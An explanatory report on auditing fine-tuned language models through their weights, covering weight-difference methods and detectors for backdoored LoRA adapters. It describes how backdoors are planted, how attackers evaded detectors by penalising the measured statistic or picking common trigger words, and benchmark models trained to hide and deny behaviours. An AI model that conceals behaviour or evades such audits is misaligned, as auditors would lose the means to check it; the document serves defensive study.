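# Using measurements of a model's weights to audit and approve AI systems, and the access this requires

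## What a weight audit is and what it could decide

A weight audit examines the numbers inside an artificial intelligence (AI) model to help someone decide whether to release, host, install or restrict that model. Training sets these numbers, called weights or parameters, and together with the architecture (the fixed plan of which calculation follows which) they determine what the model computes for a given input. The assessor examines the model file, sometimes without running the model, whereas an AI audit usually involves sending prompts to the model and judging its answers.

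### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. That list passes through a stack of layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with over 100 expert contributors, describes each layer as a set of nodes connected to the next layer, and a weight as the strength of one connection. A layer's weights are stored in matrices, and most of the computation is matrix multiplication. Suppose a layer receives the input (3, 1) and its matrix has the rows (2, 0) and (1, −1). The first output is 2×3 + 0×1 = 6 and the second is 1×3 − 1×1 = 2.

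The pair (6, 2) is an example of activations, the intermediate values a model computes while processing a particular input. The next layer takes them as input, and the last layer scores every token in the vocabulary. The software uses these scores to pick the next token of the answer. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. A different prompt produces different activations but leaves the weights unchanged.

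Developers first train a model on billions or trillions of examples, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. The result is a base model. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and its checkpoint takes up about 350 gigabytes. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from a checkpoint and changes some or all of the weights. For any one matrix, the weight difference, ΔW, is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights. Auditors care about ΔW because it isolates the changes someone made to a model the auditors may already know and trust.

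If fine-tuning changes every weight, the difference ΔW contains as many numbers as the model itself. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) represents ΔW with far fewer. It leaves the base matrix W₀ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the difference, so the layer computes h = W₀x + BAx. The rank r, the width of the thin matrices, can be very low. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size in GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, whereas B and A at rank 4 hold about 98,000 in total. When Hu and colleagues adapted only two kinds of matrix in GPT-3 at that rank, the file for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

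A LoRA adapter file is convenient for an auditor because it contains only ΔW, the change to the base weights. But a developer can also add ΔW to the base weights and distribute only the sum. The result looks like any other checkpoint, and an auditor needs the base model to recover ΔW by subtraction.

### Three kinds of evidence about a hidden behaviour

Backdoors are the standard motivation for weight audits. A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained small language models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and made the user's wrong suggestion the target answer. Without the phrase, models of this kind answer about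 88% of test questions correctly, and their answers don't reveal the phrase. With it, a model with a working backdoor repeats the user's error nearly every time.

An auditor could look for this backdoor by running the model and reading its outputs, which are the most direct evidence because they are what affect people. But "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, and the model's vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows nearly six quintillion sequences of that length, too many to test. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so they rely on hunches about which ones matter, and that such tests have proved unreliable for finding backdoors.

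Reading activations means running the model and recording its internal values as well as its answers. This gives a finer picture, but it still depends on which inputs the auditor feeds in. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, tested how much this matters on a model from a backdoor-finding competition, which refuses harmful requests unless a trigger is present. They applied principal component analysis, a technique that finds the directions in which data vary most, to the activations. With plenty of triggered prompts in the data, the triggered and ordinary prompts fell into separate groups. With three they did not, and among messier real-life prompts even 100 triggered ones, a tenth as many as the ordinary ones, were too few. An auditor who does not know the trigger has none at all. (This is one model and one family of techniques, in a paper that proposes a rival method, though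 the underlying difficulty seems hard to escape.)

Weight evidence comes from the model's file. Without running the suspect model, Khilar subtracts a trusted reference model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Ranking tokens by this raw score is nearly useless, because fine-tuning the same base model tends to amplify the same directions whatever the training was for. Two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a handful of harmless fine-tunes to find which token stands out in the suspect in particular. For the example above, the top candidate out of 49,152 tokens was "ledger".

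Some methods combine weights and activations. Zhong and Raghunathan take the main directions of ΔW from the weight file, then run the model and check whether its activations align unusually closely with them. Across 13 backdoored models, this flagged between 44% and 100% of responses to triggered prompts and falsely flagged fewer than 1.2% of harmless ones. The auditor doesn't need an example of the trigger to set this up, but the method detects a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger. It is therefore better suited to monitoring a deployed model than to approving one before deployment.

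An auditor can examine a model's weights without choosing any inputs. Whatever makes a model respond to "Quartz ledger:" is already in the weight file, even if no tester ever thinks of the phrase. Reading only the file also avoids running suspect software. It can take little enough computation to do in bulk, which matters because so many models are in circulation. Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of a single model, Llama-2 7B, available for download in July 2025. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a detector that uses only the adapter file and perfectly separated poisoned from benign adapters on held-out sets for three model families.

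A file can contain the information without anyone being able to extract it. The adapter study left attackers who know about the detector to future work, which is a serious gap given Khilar's results. Khilar's method recovered a trigger token from 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker's training also penalised the statistic that the method computes, the method recovered no trigger tokens from eight models, and every backdoor still worked. Khilar also cites cryptographic proofs that, for certain kinds of network, someone who constructs the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient auditor could detect from the parameters. Those proofs do not cover an attacker who has to install the backdoor by fine-tuning on poisoned data, which is the case that most of the practical work addresses.

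### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

What an auditor can measure depends on their access to the system. Casper and colleagues describe three levels of access with terms borrowed from software testing. Black-box access lets a person send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as some activations or the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change to a weight or input would change the result), and the ability to fine-tune it. They add a separate category, outside-the-box access, for information about how developers built and deployed the system, such as training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

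A weight audit needs white-box access or what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the weights but cannot copy them. Outside auditors seldom have either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most current third-party evaluations have black-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access and argues that deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous capability.

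Papers define grey-box and white-box access differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating AI incidents, defines grey-box access as having the records of a deployment (server logs, prompts, traces of the model's actions) but none of the model's internals. Its definition of white-box access includes the training data. An auditor who reports "grey-box access" may therefore have seen activations, or only log files, which provide no evidence about the model's internals.

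### Who decides, and about what

A provider, the organisation that develops a model or places it on the market, decides whether to release a checkpoint. It holds the weights, the base model and the training data, so it can make any existing measurement. But it also has an interest in the result, which is one reason to bring in outside auditors. Charnock and colleagues report that the leading companies increasingly use external evaluations when assessing whether a model is safe to deploy. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work as embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access to internal models, data and staff. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that they may receive model checkpoints. A weight audit requires checkpoints, although the assessments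 ITPro describes concern alignment, safeguards and monitoring more broadly.

A model hub, a website where people share models, decides whether to accept an upload and what warning to attach. *Malware Scanning*, from the large hub Hugging Face, explains that an automatic scanner checks every file each time someone commits a change, and that visitors see a warning if it finds a file unsafe. These scans look for conventional malware. Some file formats can carry code that runs when a user loads the model, and Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes a tool from the security firm JFrog that searches model files for such code and analyses whether it is malicious. A learned backdoor is stored in the values of the weights, not in code of this kind, and neither page describes a check for it. To check for backdoors, a hub would have to add a weight measurement and run it on a very large number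 of files from strangers.

A company that installs a downloaded model has the weights, and often the base model too, but it rarely has the training data and may know little about whoever did the fine-tuning. It can reject the model, install it, or install it with a monitor of the kind Zhong and Raghunathan propose. A company that rents a model over the internet can't examine the weights, so it must rely on its own tests and what the provider tells it.

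A regulator could restrict a model, order its withdrawal or set conditions on its use. *AI Forensics* gives an external regulator as its typical example of someone with black-box access, since deeper access requires the cooperation of whoever holds the model. The law does not always require an audit. California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, and Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that they regulate who may conduct audits but do not require companies to have one to do business in the state.

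Anyone who wants to base one of these decisions on a weight measurement needs to know what the measurement shows, how often it is wrong, who can make it, and how long it stays valid.

A measurement can show less than it seems to. Khilar restored every weight that the method scans to its base value, and the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. The method had found a trace that accompanies the trigger, but the mechanism that responds to the trigger was at least partly in other weights. A tester can use such a trace to choose which word to try next, but it would be a poor basis for claiming that someone has repaired the model.

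A method's false positive rate is the share of sound models that it wrongly flags, and its miss rate is the share of bad models that it fails to flag. Published figures often rest on few models. In one of Khilar's tests, the improved method flagged none of six clean models, which is encouraging, but a method that wrongly flags 40% of clean models would still flag none of six about one time in twenty.

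An auditor who has only the model's weight file may not be able to make the measurement. Khilar's method also requires the base model and about five harmless fine-tunes of it. When Zhong and Raghunathan tried their method without a base model to subtract, detection was perfect on some models and close to chance on others.

A finding applies only to the checkpoint that the auditor measured. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how providers keep fine-tuning models after deployment, and anyone can alter an open-weight model, one whose weights are free to download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must consider what the model could do after malicious fine-tuning. Hugging Face handles the equivalent problem in malware by rescanning at every commit, so each result belongs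 to one version of one file.

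## Measuring what fine-tuning changed in a model

For a model with seven billion weights, the weight difference ΔW can contain seven billion numbers, too many for a person to read. Several methods published since 2025 reduce them to something usable, such as a few main directions of change, a score, or a description in English.

### Splitting the difference into directions

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

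ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u (both of length 1) and a strength σ, called a singular value. The pieces are numbered from strongest to weakest. The u's are all at right angles to each other, and so are the v's. If the layer's input is exactly v₁, the fine-tuned layer's output differs from the base layer's output by σ₁ times u₁.

Suppose ΔW has the rows (1.8, −0.08) and (2.4, 0.06). The input (1, 0) changes the output by (1.8, 2.4), which has length 3 and points along u₁ = (0.6, 0.8). The input (0, 1) changes it by (−0.08, 0.06), which has length 0.1 and is at right angles to the first change. The singular values are therefore 3 and 0.1. The squares of all four entries add up to 9.01, and the first direction accounts for 9 of that, so an auditor who keeps only that direction keeps 99.9% of this total.

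The weight matrices in real models have thousands of directions, and fine-tuning may concentrate the change in a few of them or spread it over many. Stable rank, a common measure of this, is the total squared change divided by the square of the change's largest singular value. In this example it is 9.01/9, or about 1.001. If fine-tuning had changed ten directions equally, the stable rank would be 10.

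A large direction in the weight change can reflect a behaviour because of how training updates the weights. When a model trains on one example, the change to a weight matrix combines the layer's input on that example with an error signal for the layer's output. Zhong and Raghunathan show that if gradient descent keeps fitting one fixed input, the total change has a single direction, however many steps it takes. Training in a backdoor roughly approximates this, because many of the examples contain the same trigger. The layer's inputs therefore have something in common, and training pushes the output the same way each time. The common part of the changes accumulates, while the changes from unrelated examples partly cancel.

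This is only an intuition, because no theorem guarantees that training puts each behaviour in its own direction. The largest direction also may not be the one an auditor cares about. In the competition model that refuses harmful requests unless a trigger is present, Zhong and Raghunathan found that the twelfth-largest direction in one matrix cleanly separated triggered prompts from all the others.

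### WeightWatch: directions from the weights, flags from the activations

The first stage of WeightWatch, Zhong and Raghunathan's method, uses only the model files. Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Each block ends in a matrix that writes its result into the list of numbers passed to the next layer. WeightWatch computes ΔW for these two matrices in every layer, applies SVD, and keeps the k output directions with the largest singular values. Zhong and Raghunathan use k = 20, so a model with 32 layers yields 2 × 20 × 32 = 1,280 directions.

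The second stage requires running the model. For every token, the software computes the cosine similarity between the activation and each direction. This is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. With u₁ = (0.6, 0.8), an activation of (5, 0) has a similarity of 0.6, and an activation of (3, 4) has a similarity of 1. While the model handles ordinary traffic, the software records the lowest and highest similarity so far for each direction. If that range runs from −0.2 to 0.7, the software accepts (5, 0) but flags (3, 4) because its similarity is outside the range. It then extends the range to 1.

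Because of this widening, WeightWatch is designed to catch a backdoor the first time somebody uses it. If nobody acts on the flag, the next use of the same trigger may fall inside the widened range. Someone with only the model file can compute the 1,280 directions but can't produce a flag from them.

A counting argument gives the false positive rate. Suppose the software has processed n − 1 ordinary inputs and another ordinary input arrives. Any of the n inputs is equally likely to have the highest similarity along a given direction, so the new one exceeds the old maximum with probability 1/n. It falls below the old minimum with the same probability. With t directions there are 2t ways to raise a false flag, so the chance of at least one is no more than 2t/n. If the 2t events were independent, the chance would be

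1 − (1 − 1/n)^(2t),

which is nearly the same number when n is large. For t = 1,280 this gives about 23% after 10,000 inputs, 5% after 50,000 and 0.26% after a million.

In the experiments, calibrating on about 50,000 conversations gave false-flag rates around or below 1%, well under the formula's 5%. This is probably because an unusual conversation tends to leave the normal range along many directions at once, and the formula counts each of them separately. The argument also assumes that future traffic resembles past traffic. If a service suddenly gains users who write in another language, false flags could rise.

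The revised version of the paper replaces the early results on 13 backdoored models with nine setups and 55 checkpoints, which include LoRA adapters, full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on poisoned human feedback. In eight of the nine setups WeightWatch flagged at least 93% of responses to triggered prompts, and false positive rates on ordinary traffic were between 0.2% and 0.7%. (Even 0.5% would mean 5,000 false flags per million conversations, so somebody has to review them.)

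The ninth setup is the most informative for an auditor. WeightWatch flagged 67% of the responses but only 27% of the prompts, which it checked before the model started to answer. The trigger was any one of the words "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI". Two of these are common in ordinary conversations, and Zhong and Raghunathan think the calibration traffic had widened the normal range to include them. Detection was much better when they repeated the test with different words. An attacker who knows about the method could presumably choose common words to evade it.

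WeightWatch did much better than two alternatives on five models trained on poisoned feedback. At a false positive rate of 2%, a black-box detector called BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts. A cruder measure, the distance a prompt's activations moved between the base and the fine-tuned model, caught between 12% and 97%. WeightWatch caught at least 98.7% with fewer than 2% false positives. The cruder measure is less accurate because these models had also undergone safety training, which moves activations a long way too. WeightWatch can distinguish the effects of poisoning from those of safety training because it looks at separate directions instead of a single distance.

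Zhong and Raghunathan also tested WeightWatch on three models that had undergone unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to make a model forget a topic. An auditor would want to know when a user raises the supposedly forgotten material. WeightWatch flagged 91% of responses about Harry Potter from a model trained to forget the books, and 95% of the relevant responses from a model trained to break off harmful output. It flagged only 36% of the relevant responses from a model whose developers had tried to remove hazardous biological and cyber knowledge. False positives were below 2% for all three. So the method's success depends heavily on how the fine-tuning was done, which an auditor often doesn't know.

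### Reading the directions before deployment

A provider or company deciding before deployment has no live traffic to monitor, so Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million stored conversations through fine-tuned versions of three open-weight models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, they collected the ten conversations with the highest similarity to it and the ten with the lowest. They had another language model, GPT-5.1, summarise in at most ten words what each set had in common, then searched the summaries for keywords.

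Emoji appeared in the summaries for 26 of Qwen's directions, one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. The words "math" or "formula" appeared in 5.3% of Llama's summaries, 2.1% of Qwen's and 1.5% of OLMo's. Only Qwen had directions related to political content, including Chinese political essays. All three models had at least one direction for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, something most people would not have thought to test for.

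These summaries are guesses about what a direction does, so Zhong and Raghunathan checked some of them against the models' behaviour. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its responses, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. On 30 competition mathematics problems, they counted answers containing the word "first", a rough sign of step-by-step working. Qwen used it in 77% of its answers, Llama in 70% and OLMo in 30%. OLMo used emoji more often than Llama, the reverse of what their direction counts would suggest, but both of those counts are tiny.

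OLMo's public training data allowed a second check. Midjourney content made up only 0.10% to 0.13% of the sampled examples, so even a very rare topic can produce its own directions. That percentage is imprecise because it represents three or four examples in a sample of 3,000. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the data but produced no directions, and mathematics made up 4.8% to 7.7% but produced few. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that this data may not have changed the model much, since OLMo remained poor at mathematics. That is plausible, but an auditor can't use the absence of a direction as evidence that a topic was absent from the training data.

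If none of the million conversations contains a backdoor's trigger, the extreme examples won't reveal the backdoor. The method can therefore turn up unexpected results, but finding nothing isn't enough to approve a model.

The method also depends on having the base model to subtract. Without it, detection rates on the five models with poisoned feedback ranged from 7% on one to 100% on two, at a false positive rate of about 10%. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that patterns left over from the random initial weights obscure the later changes.

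### Keeping only the strongest direction

In SVD rank truncation, the auditor uses the same decomposition to replace each matrix of ΔW with its strongest piece, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ. The auditor then adds the result to the base model and questions the new model. In the small example, the truncated ΔW would have the rows (1.8, 0) and (2.4, 0).

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, tests the method on the models of *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them. The benchmark's developers first trained a behaviour into each model and then trained the model not to admit to it. If the behaviour sits in the strongest direction and the denial in weaker ones, truncation should remove the denial and leave a model that admits to the behaviour. There was some reason to expect this in the benchmark's adapters, because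 most of their matrices had stable ranks between 1 and 2.

In the method's first tests, the truncated model answered 15 general questions about its possible quirks. One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. The full model made bland remarks about hedging too much, whereas the truncated model suggested that it might be too agreeable with people who claim certain professional affiliations. A language model acting as the investigator read the 15 answers and listed ten possible behaviours. The test counted as a success if one of the ten was right.

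The success rate was 85% to 98% for models trained on documents that described the behaviour, but 18% to 38% for models trained on conversations that demonstrated it, which is close to what existing tools achieve. One likely reason for the difference is that only the models trained on documents learned to describe the behaviour as well as perform it. The changes in the conversation-trained adapters were also less concentrated, which would make the behaviour harder to isolate.

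Changes spread across many directions are a more general problem. In a small follow-up on a model with 52 trained-in biases, keeping only the strongest direction revealed none of them, while keeping two or three directions revealed three of the biases. Most commercial fine-tuning mixes many tasks, so there may be no dominant direction to keep. *AuditBench* warns that its models are narrow fine-tunes, which may be easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour emerged more diffusely.

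Truncation gives the auditor a lead about what to test, but the answers come from an altered model that nobody will deploy, so whatever they reveal still needs confirming on the original. The auditor may not need access to the weights. The conference paper also describes adversarial decoding, which compares the scores that the fine-tuned model and a reference give to each possible next token, and boosts the tokens on which they differ. This performed as well as truncation, and it worked without the base model when the reference was a model with a safety prompt. The paper calls it a black-box method, but seeing token scores counts as grey-box access under the definitions of Casper and colleagues.

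### Comparing an update with known good and bad ones

Instead of asking what changed, an auditor can ask whether the model moved towards a particular trait. One way is to build a contrastive weight vector. The auditor fine-tunes one copy of a model to show the trait, for example flattery, and another copy to show the opposite. If θ₊ and θ₋ are the two sets of weights, the vector is

w = θ₊ − θ₋.

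Effects common to both training runs, such as the effects of the examples' topic or format, should largely cancel. The auditor then computes the cosine similarity between w and the ΔW of the model under audit, treating each as one long list of numbers. A high value suggests that fine-tuning pushed the model towards the trait.

This method doesn't require running the audited model or finding a prompt on which it misbehaves. In experiments, "evil" vectors of this kind have separated most of the updates that produced emergent misalignment (broad bad behaviour after training on a narrow bad task) from harmless ones, with a few odd exceptions. But the result is a single number, and it's hard to know how to act on a moderately high one. The vector also captures only the version of the trait that the auditor knew how to train. If a model behaves badly because of how it reasons through a situation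 at run time, its weight change (ΔW) may not resemble the vector at all.

*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a related idea on a much larger scale. Its method, TRACE, is designed to detect supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) that teaches a model to comply with harmful requests. The auditor first fine-tunes reference copies of the base model on harmful compliance, on refusals, and on ordinary useful tasks. The average update in each group serves as a reference point, and TRACE combines the refusal and ordinary-task averages, with equal weight, into one non-harmful reference.

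The next step is to approximate the unknown update as a mixture, γ_C times the harmful reference plus γ_N times the non-harmful one, with neither coefficient below zero. The score is

s_H = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N),

with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. If the best fit is 0.2 of the harmful reference and 0.6 of the non-harmful one, the score is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Bao and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean that a quarter of the training data was harmful. The score gives an order, in which models with more harmful training should come out higher.

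To test the order, they trained 760 checkpoints from four base models on data with between 0% and 100% harmful examples. The rank correlation between the harmful share and the score was at least 0.986 for every base model. They also ran a control, which matters in practice because safety teams train on harmful prompts too. The models in each pair saw the same prompts in the same order and differed only in the answers, which taught one model to comply and the other to refuse. As the share of harmful prompts rose, the score rose for the models trained to comply and generally fell for those trained to refuse.

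Bao and colleagues measure how well a score separates harmful from harmless checkpoints using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful checkpoint scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. TRACE reached 0.99 on the matched pairs and almost exactly 1 when the harmful data came from a different source than the references. Oddly, it did worst, at 0.91, on data similar to that of its references. The overall size of ΔW reached only 0.64 to 0.74, so a large update is weak evidence that a checkpoint is harmful.

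A score built from WeightWatch's SVD features did even worse, at 0.57 to 0.66. This is not a fair test of WeightWatch as a monitor, because the score used no activations and used different matrices from those Zhong and Raghunathan chose. But the result suggests that the main directions of ΔW alone are a poor basis for accepting or rejecting a file. TRACE has the advantage of examples that show what harmful training does to this particular base model.

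Across 300 checkpoints, models with higher scores were also more likely to give harmful answers under four known attacks, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.93 depending on the base model. The ordering held on two of the base models when Bao and colleagues fine-tuned on 10,000 varied examples instead of 100, which is closer to the broad mixtures that developers use.

On models with a backdoor that produced toxic answers, however, the original version of TRACE had an AUROC of 0.23, which is worse than guessing. Its score tended to rank the backdoored models as less harmful than the clean ones. Adding 24 backdoored reference models for each base model raised the AUROC to 0.72, ranging from 0.56 on one base model to 0.99 on another. These references contained the same type of attack as the models under test, and an auditor who faces an unknown attack wouldn't have such references.

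Four to eight references per group worked nearly as well as the full bank of 16, but the auditor needs a new set for each base model. There is also no general "harmful direction" that auditors can reuse. For three of the four base models, the direction from harmless to harmful was almost completely different in LoRA adapters and in full fine-tuning, with a cosine similarity below 0.01, although references of one kind still ranked checkpoints of the other kind well. Bao and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, on models of up to 32 billion weights. It is still unknown whether the score works after reinforcement learning or after several stages of training.

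### Training a model to describe its own changes

A score gives little information about what a model has learned. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents Diff Interpretation Tuning, a method for describing what was learned in words. It trains a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model answer questions about how it differs from its base model.

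Goel and colleagues trained the interpreting adapter on fine-tuned models whose training topics were known. They made 4,760 small fine-tunes, each of which makes the model bring up a hidden topic, such as basketball, only when the user's message begins with a code containing the right three digits. They used 4,660 of these for training and kept 100 for testing. To use the adapter, an auditor adds it to a fine-tuned model and asks, "What topic were you trained on?" A language model then rates, on a five-point scale, how similar the answer is to the true topic.

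On Qwen3-4B, answers averaged 4.76 with the adapter. Without it, the same question scored 1.21, and asking the model 20 ordinary questions did little better. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, and scores stayed above 4.5 even when the trigger was an invisible character absent from the adapter's training data. The adapter was trained only on rank-1 weight differences but also worked on higher-rank ones. On full fine-tuning, it did well for one model and noticeably worse for another.

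Of all the methods based on ΔW, this one gives auditors the most readable result, but that result is a model's output and can be wrong like any other model output. The adapter also changes the model being audited, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that it could interfere with the difference it is supposed to describe. They leave open whether the adapter works mainly by interpreting weights or activations.

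The more serious limitation is that the adapters don't transfer between kinds of change. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter to recover the headline behind a set of news stories on which a model had been fine-tuned. It scored 4.22 on that task but 1.22 on hidden topics, about the same as asking without any adapter. The topic adapter did equally badly on news. An auditor rarely knows in advance what kind of change to expect, and a real update usually contains several kinds. Goel and colleagues hope that larger and more varied training sets will help, but they haven't shown this yet.

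The adapters also failed to find triggers. When Goel and colleagues trained them to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, they got 0 out of 100 right on each of five models, no better than guessing. Khilar did recover triggers from weights, but those were ordinary words. The adapters may have failed because the model can check whether a code is correct without storing the code in a readable form. So an auditor may learn from Diff Interpretation Tuning that a model has a hidden interest in basketball without learning which users will encounter it.

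## Screening model files for tampering without running them

A model hub has too many uploads to test each one by running it. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, puts the number of LoRA adapters on public hubs in the hundreds of thousands and notes that users often install them after little more than a quick check. Test prompts would also probably miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger. The hub rarely has the training data, but it has the model files. A weight screen computes a score from the weights in each file and flags those that score above a threshold.

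### A score from five statistics

*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* starts from the idea that a backdoor is usually a simple rule, such as answering "HACKED" whenever the token "cf" appears. If that rule dominates what the adapter learned, the adapter's weight change, ΔW, should be concentrated in fewer directions than after ordinary training.

The first version of the detector examines only the 21st layer of adapters for Llama 3.2 3B. It computes ΔW for each of the four matrices in the attention block, adds the results, and applies SVD to the sum. Four of its five statistics come from the singular values. The table shows these statistics for two made-up adapters, one with an evenly spread change and one with a concentrated change.

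| Statistic | Formula | Singular values 3, 3, 2, 2 | Singular values 7, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | 3 | 7 |
| Frobenius norm (overall size of the change) | √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) | 5.1 | 7.2 |
| Energy concentration | σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Spectral entropy (how evenly the change is spread) | −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, with pₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) | 1.37 | 0.94 |

The fifth statistic, kurtosis, is high when most of the individual numbers in ΔW are close to zero and a few are extreme.

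None of these values means much until the auditor knows what is normal. The detector therefore compares each one with its average and standard deviation in 400 clean adapters. If z is the number of standard deviations above the clean average, the normalised value is

1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

which is 0.5 for an average adapter and approaches 1 for an extreme one. (Entropy gets the opposite sign, because low entropy is the suspicious direction.) Suppose clean adapters have an average concentration of 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The concentrated adapter in the table then has z = 3.5 and a normalised value of 0.97.

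The final score is a weighted sum of the five normalised values. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no prediction, sets the weights using adapters already labelled clean or poisoned. Kurtosis has a weight of 0.452 and concentration 0.353, so together they account for about 80% of the score.

The developers set the threshold using the scores of a validation set. If the clean and poisoned scores don't overlap, the threshold goes a quarter of the way up the gap between them. If they do overlap, it goes where the detection rate exceeds the false positive rate by the most. This gave a threshold of 0.718. The five weights add up to 1, so an adapter that is average on all five statistics scores 0.5, and one that is one standard deviation towards the suspicious side on all of them scores 0.73. That score is above the threshold, so harmless adapters trained in an unusual way could easily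 be flagged.

The benchmark contains 500 adapters. The 400 clean ones were trained on eight standard datasets of instructions, questions, mathematics and code. The developers made the other 100 by poisoning 1%, 3% or 5% of the training examples, using rare tokens as triggers in half of the adapters and particular phrases or patterns in the rest. In a separate test on 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters, the detector correctly classified 49 of the clean ones and 48 of the poisoned ones, an accuracy of 97%.

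The paper describes the false positive rate as under 2%, but one error in 50 is exactly 2%, and with so few adapters the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. Even at 2%, a hub would wrongly flag 2,000 of every 100,000 clean adapters. The clean test adapters also came from four of the eight datasets used to define what counts as normal, so the test gives little evidence of how the method would perform on the variety of adapters people upload.

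A later version of the study includes some evidence that the detector responds to the backdoor itself. For one matrix, its developers listed the 20 tokens that the strongest direction of ΔW promotes most and looked for words like "HACK", the attack's intended output. No such word appeared for the clean adapters. For adapters trained on data that was 5% poisoned, one ranked about fifth on average. At 1%, the list almost never included one, so lighter poisoning can be much harder to detect this way.

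### Learning the difference from labelled examples

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to label adapters as clean or backdoored, and the network learns which features of the weights matter. Its input is a stack of the ΔWs for two attention matrices in every layer. For Llama 2 7B, the stack contains about a billion numbers, whereas the spectral detector reduces each adapter to five.

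A classifier like this needs many examples, so Sun and colleagues built a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. They made the backdoored ones by poisoning 5% of the training examples. Some triggers were rare words or a fixed sentence. Other attacks rewrote the whole example with a particular sentence structure or in the style of the Bible, which would be harder to notice in the text.

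The classifier correctly labelled between 98% and 100% of new adapters when the attacks were of the same type as those in its training set. Sun and colleagues trained separate classifiers for seven base models, including one with 13 billion weights, and got similar results for all seven. In one setting, training on only 100 labelled adapters was enough for an accuracy of 97%.

The spectral detector is simpler, but its weights and threshold were also fitted to labelled poisoned adapters. In both studies, the headline accuracy comes from attacks the developers had already used to fit the detector, whereas a hub has to deal with attacks designed by others.

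### Files unlike the training examples

Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on one type of attack and tested them on another. Accuracy was usually between 50% and 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. The one exception was a classifier trained on sentence-structure triggers, which reached 95% on Bible-style triggers.

In the failed transfers, the classifiers' AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.97, so backdoored adapters still tended to score higher than clean ones. Part of the problem was a misplaced threshold, but an auditor can't know where to move it without labelled examples of the new attack. A better remedy was to train on three types of attack and average several classifiers, which raised accuracy on the fourth type to between 90% and 95%.

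A classifier can fail on adapters trained with an unfamiliar method. One trained on ordinary LoRA adapters scored at least 99% on three close variants of LoRA, and at least 96% on ranks from 8 to 2,048. On AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank of each matrix during training, it scored 50% with an AUROC of 0, meaning that it rated every backdoored adapter as less suspicious than every clean one. A classifier trained on AdaLoRA adapters was 100% accurate, so the weights did contain evidence of the backdoors, but the original classifier had learned to treat that evidence as a sign of a clean adapter.

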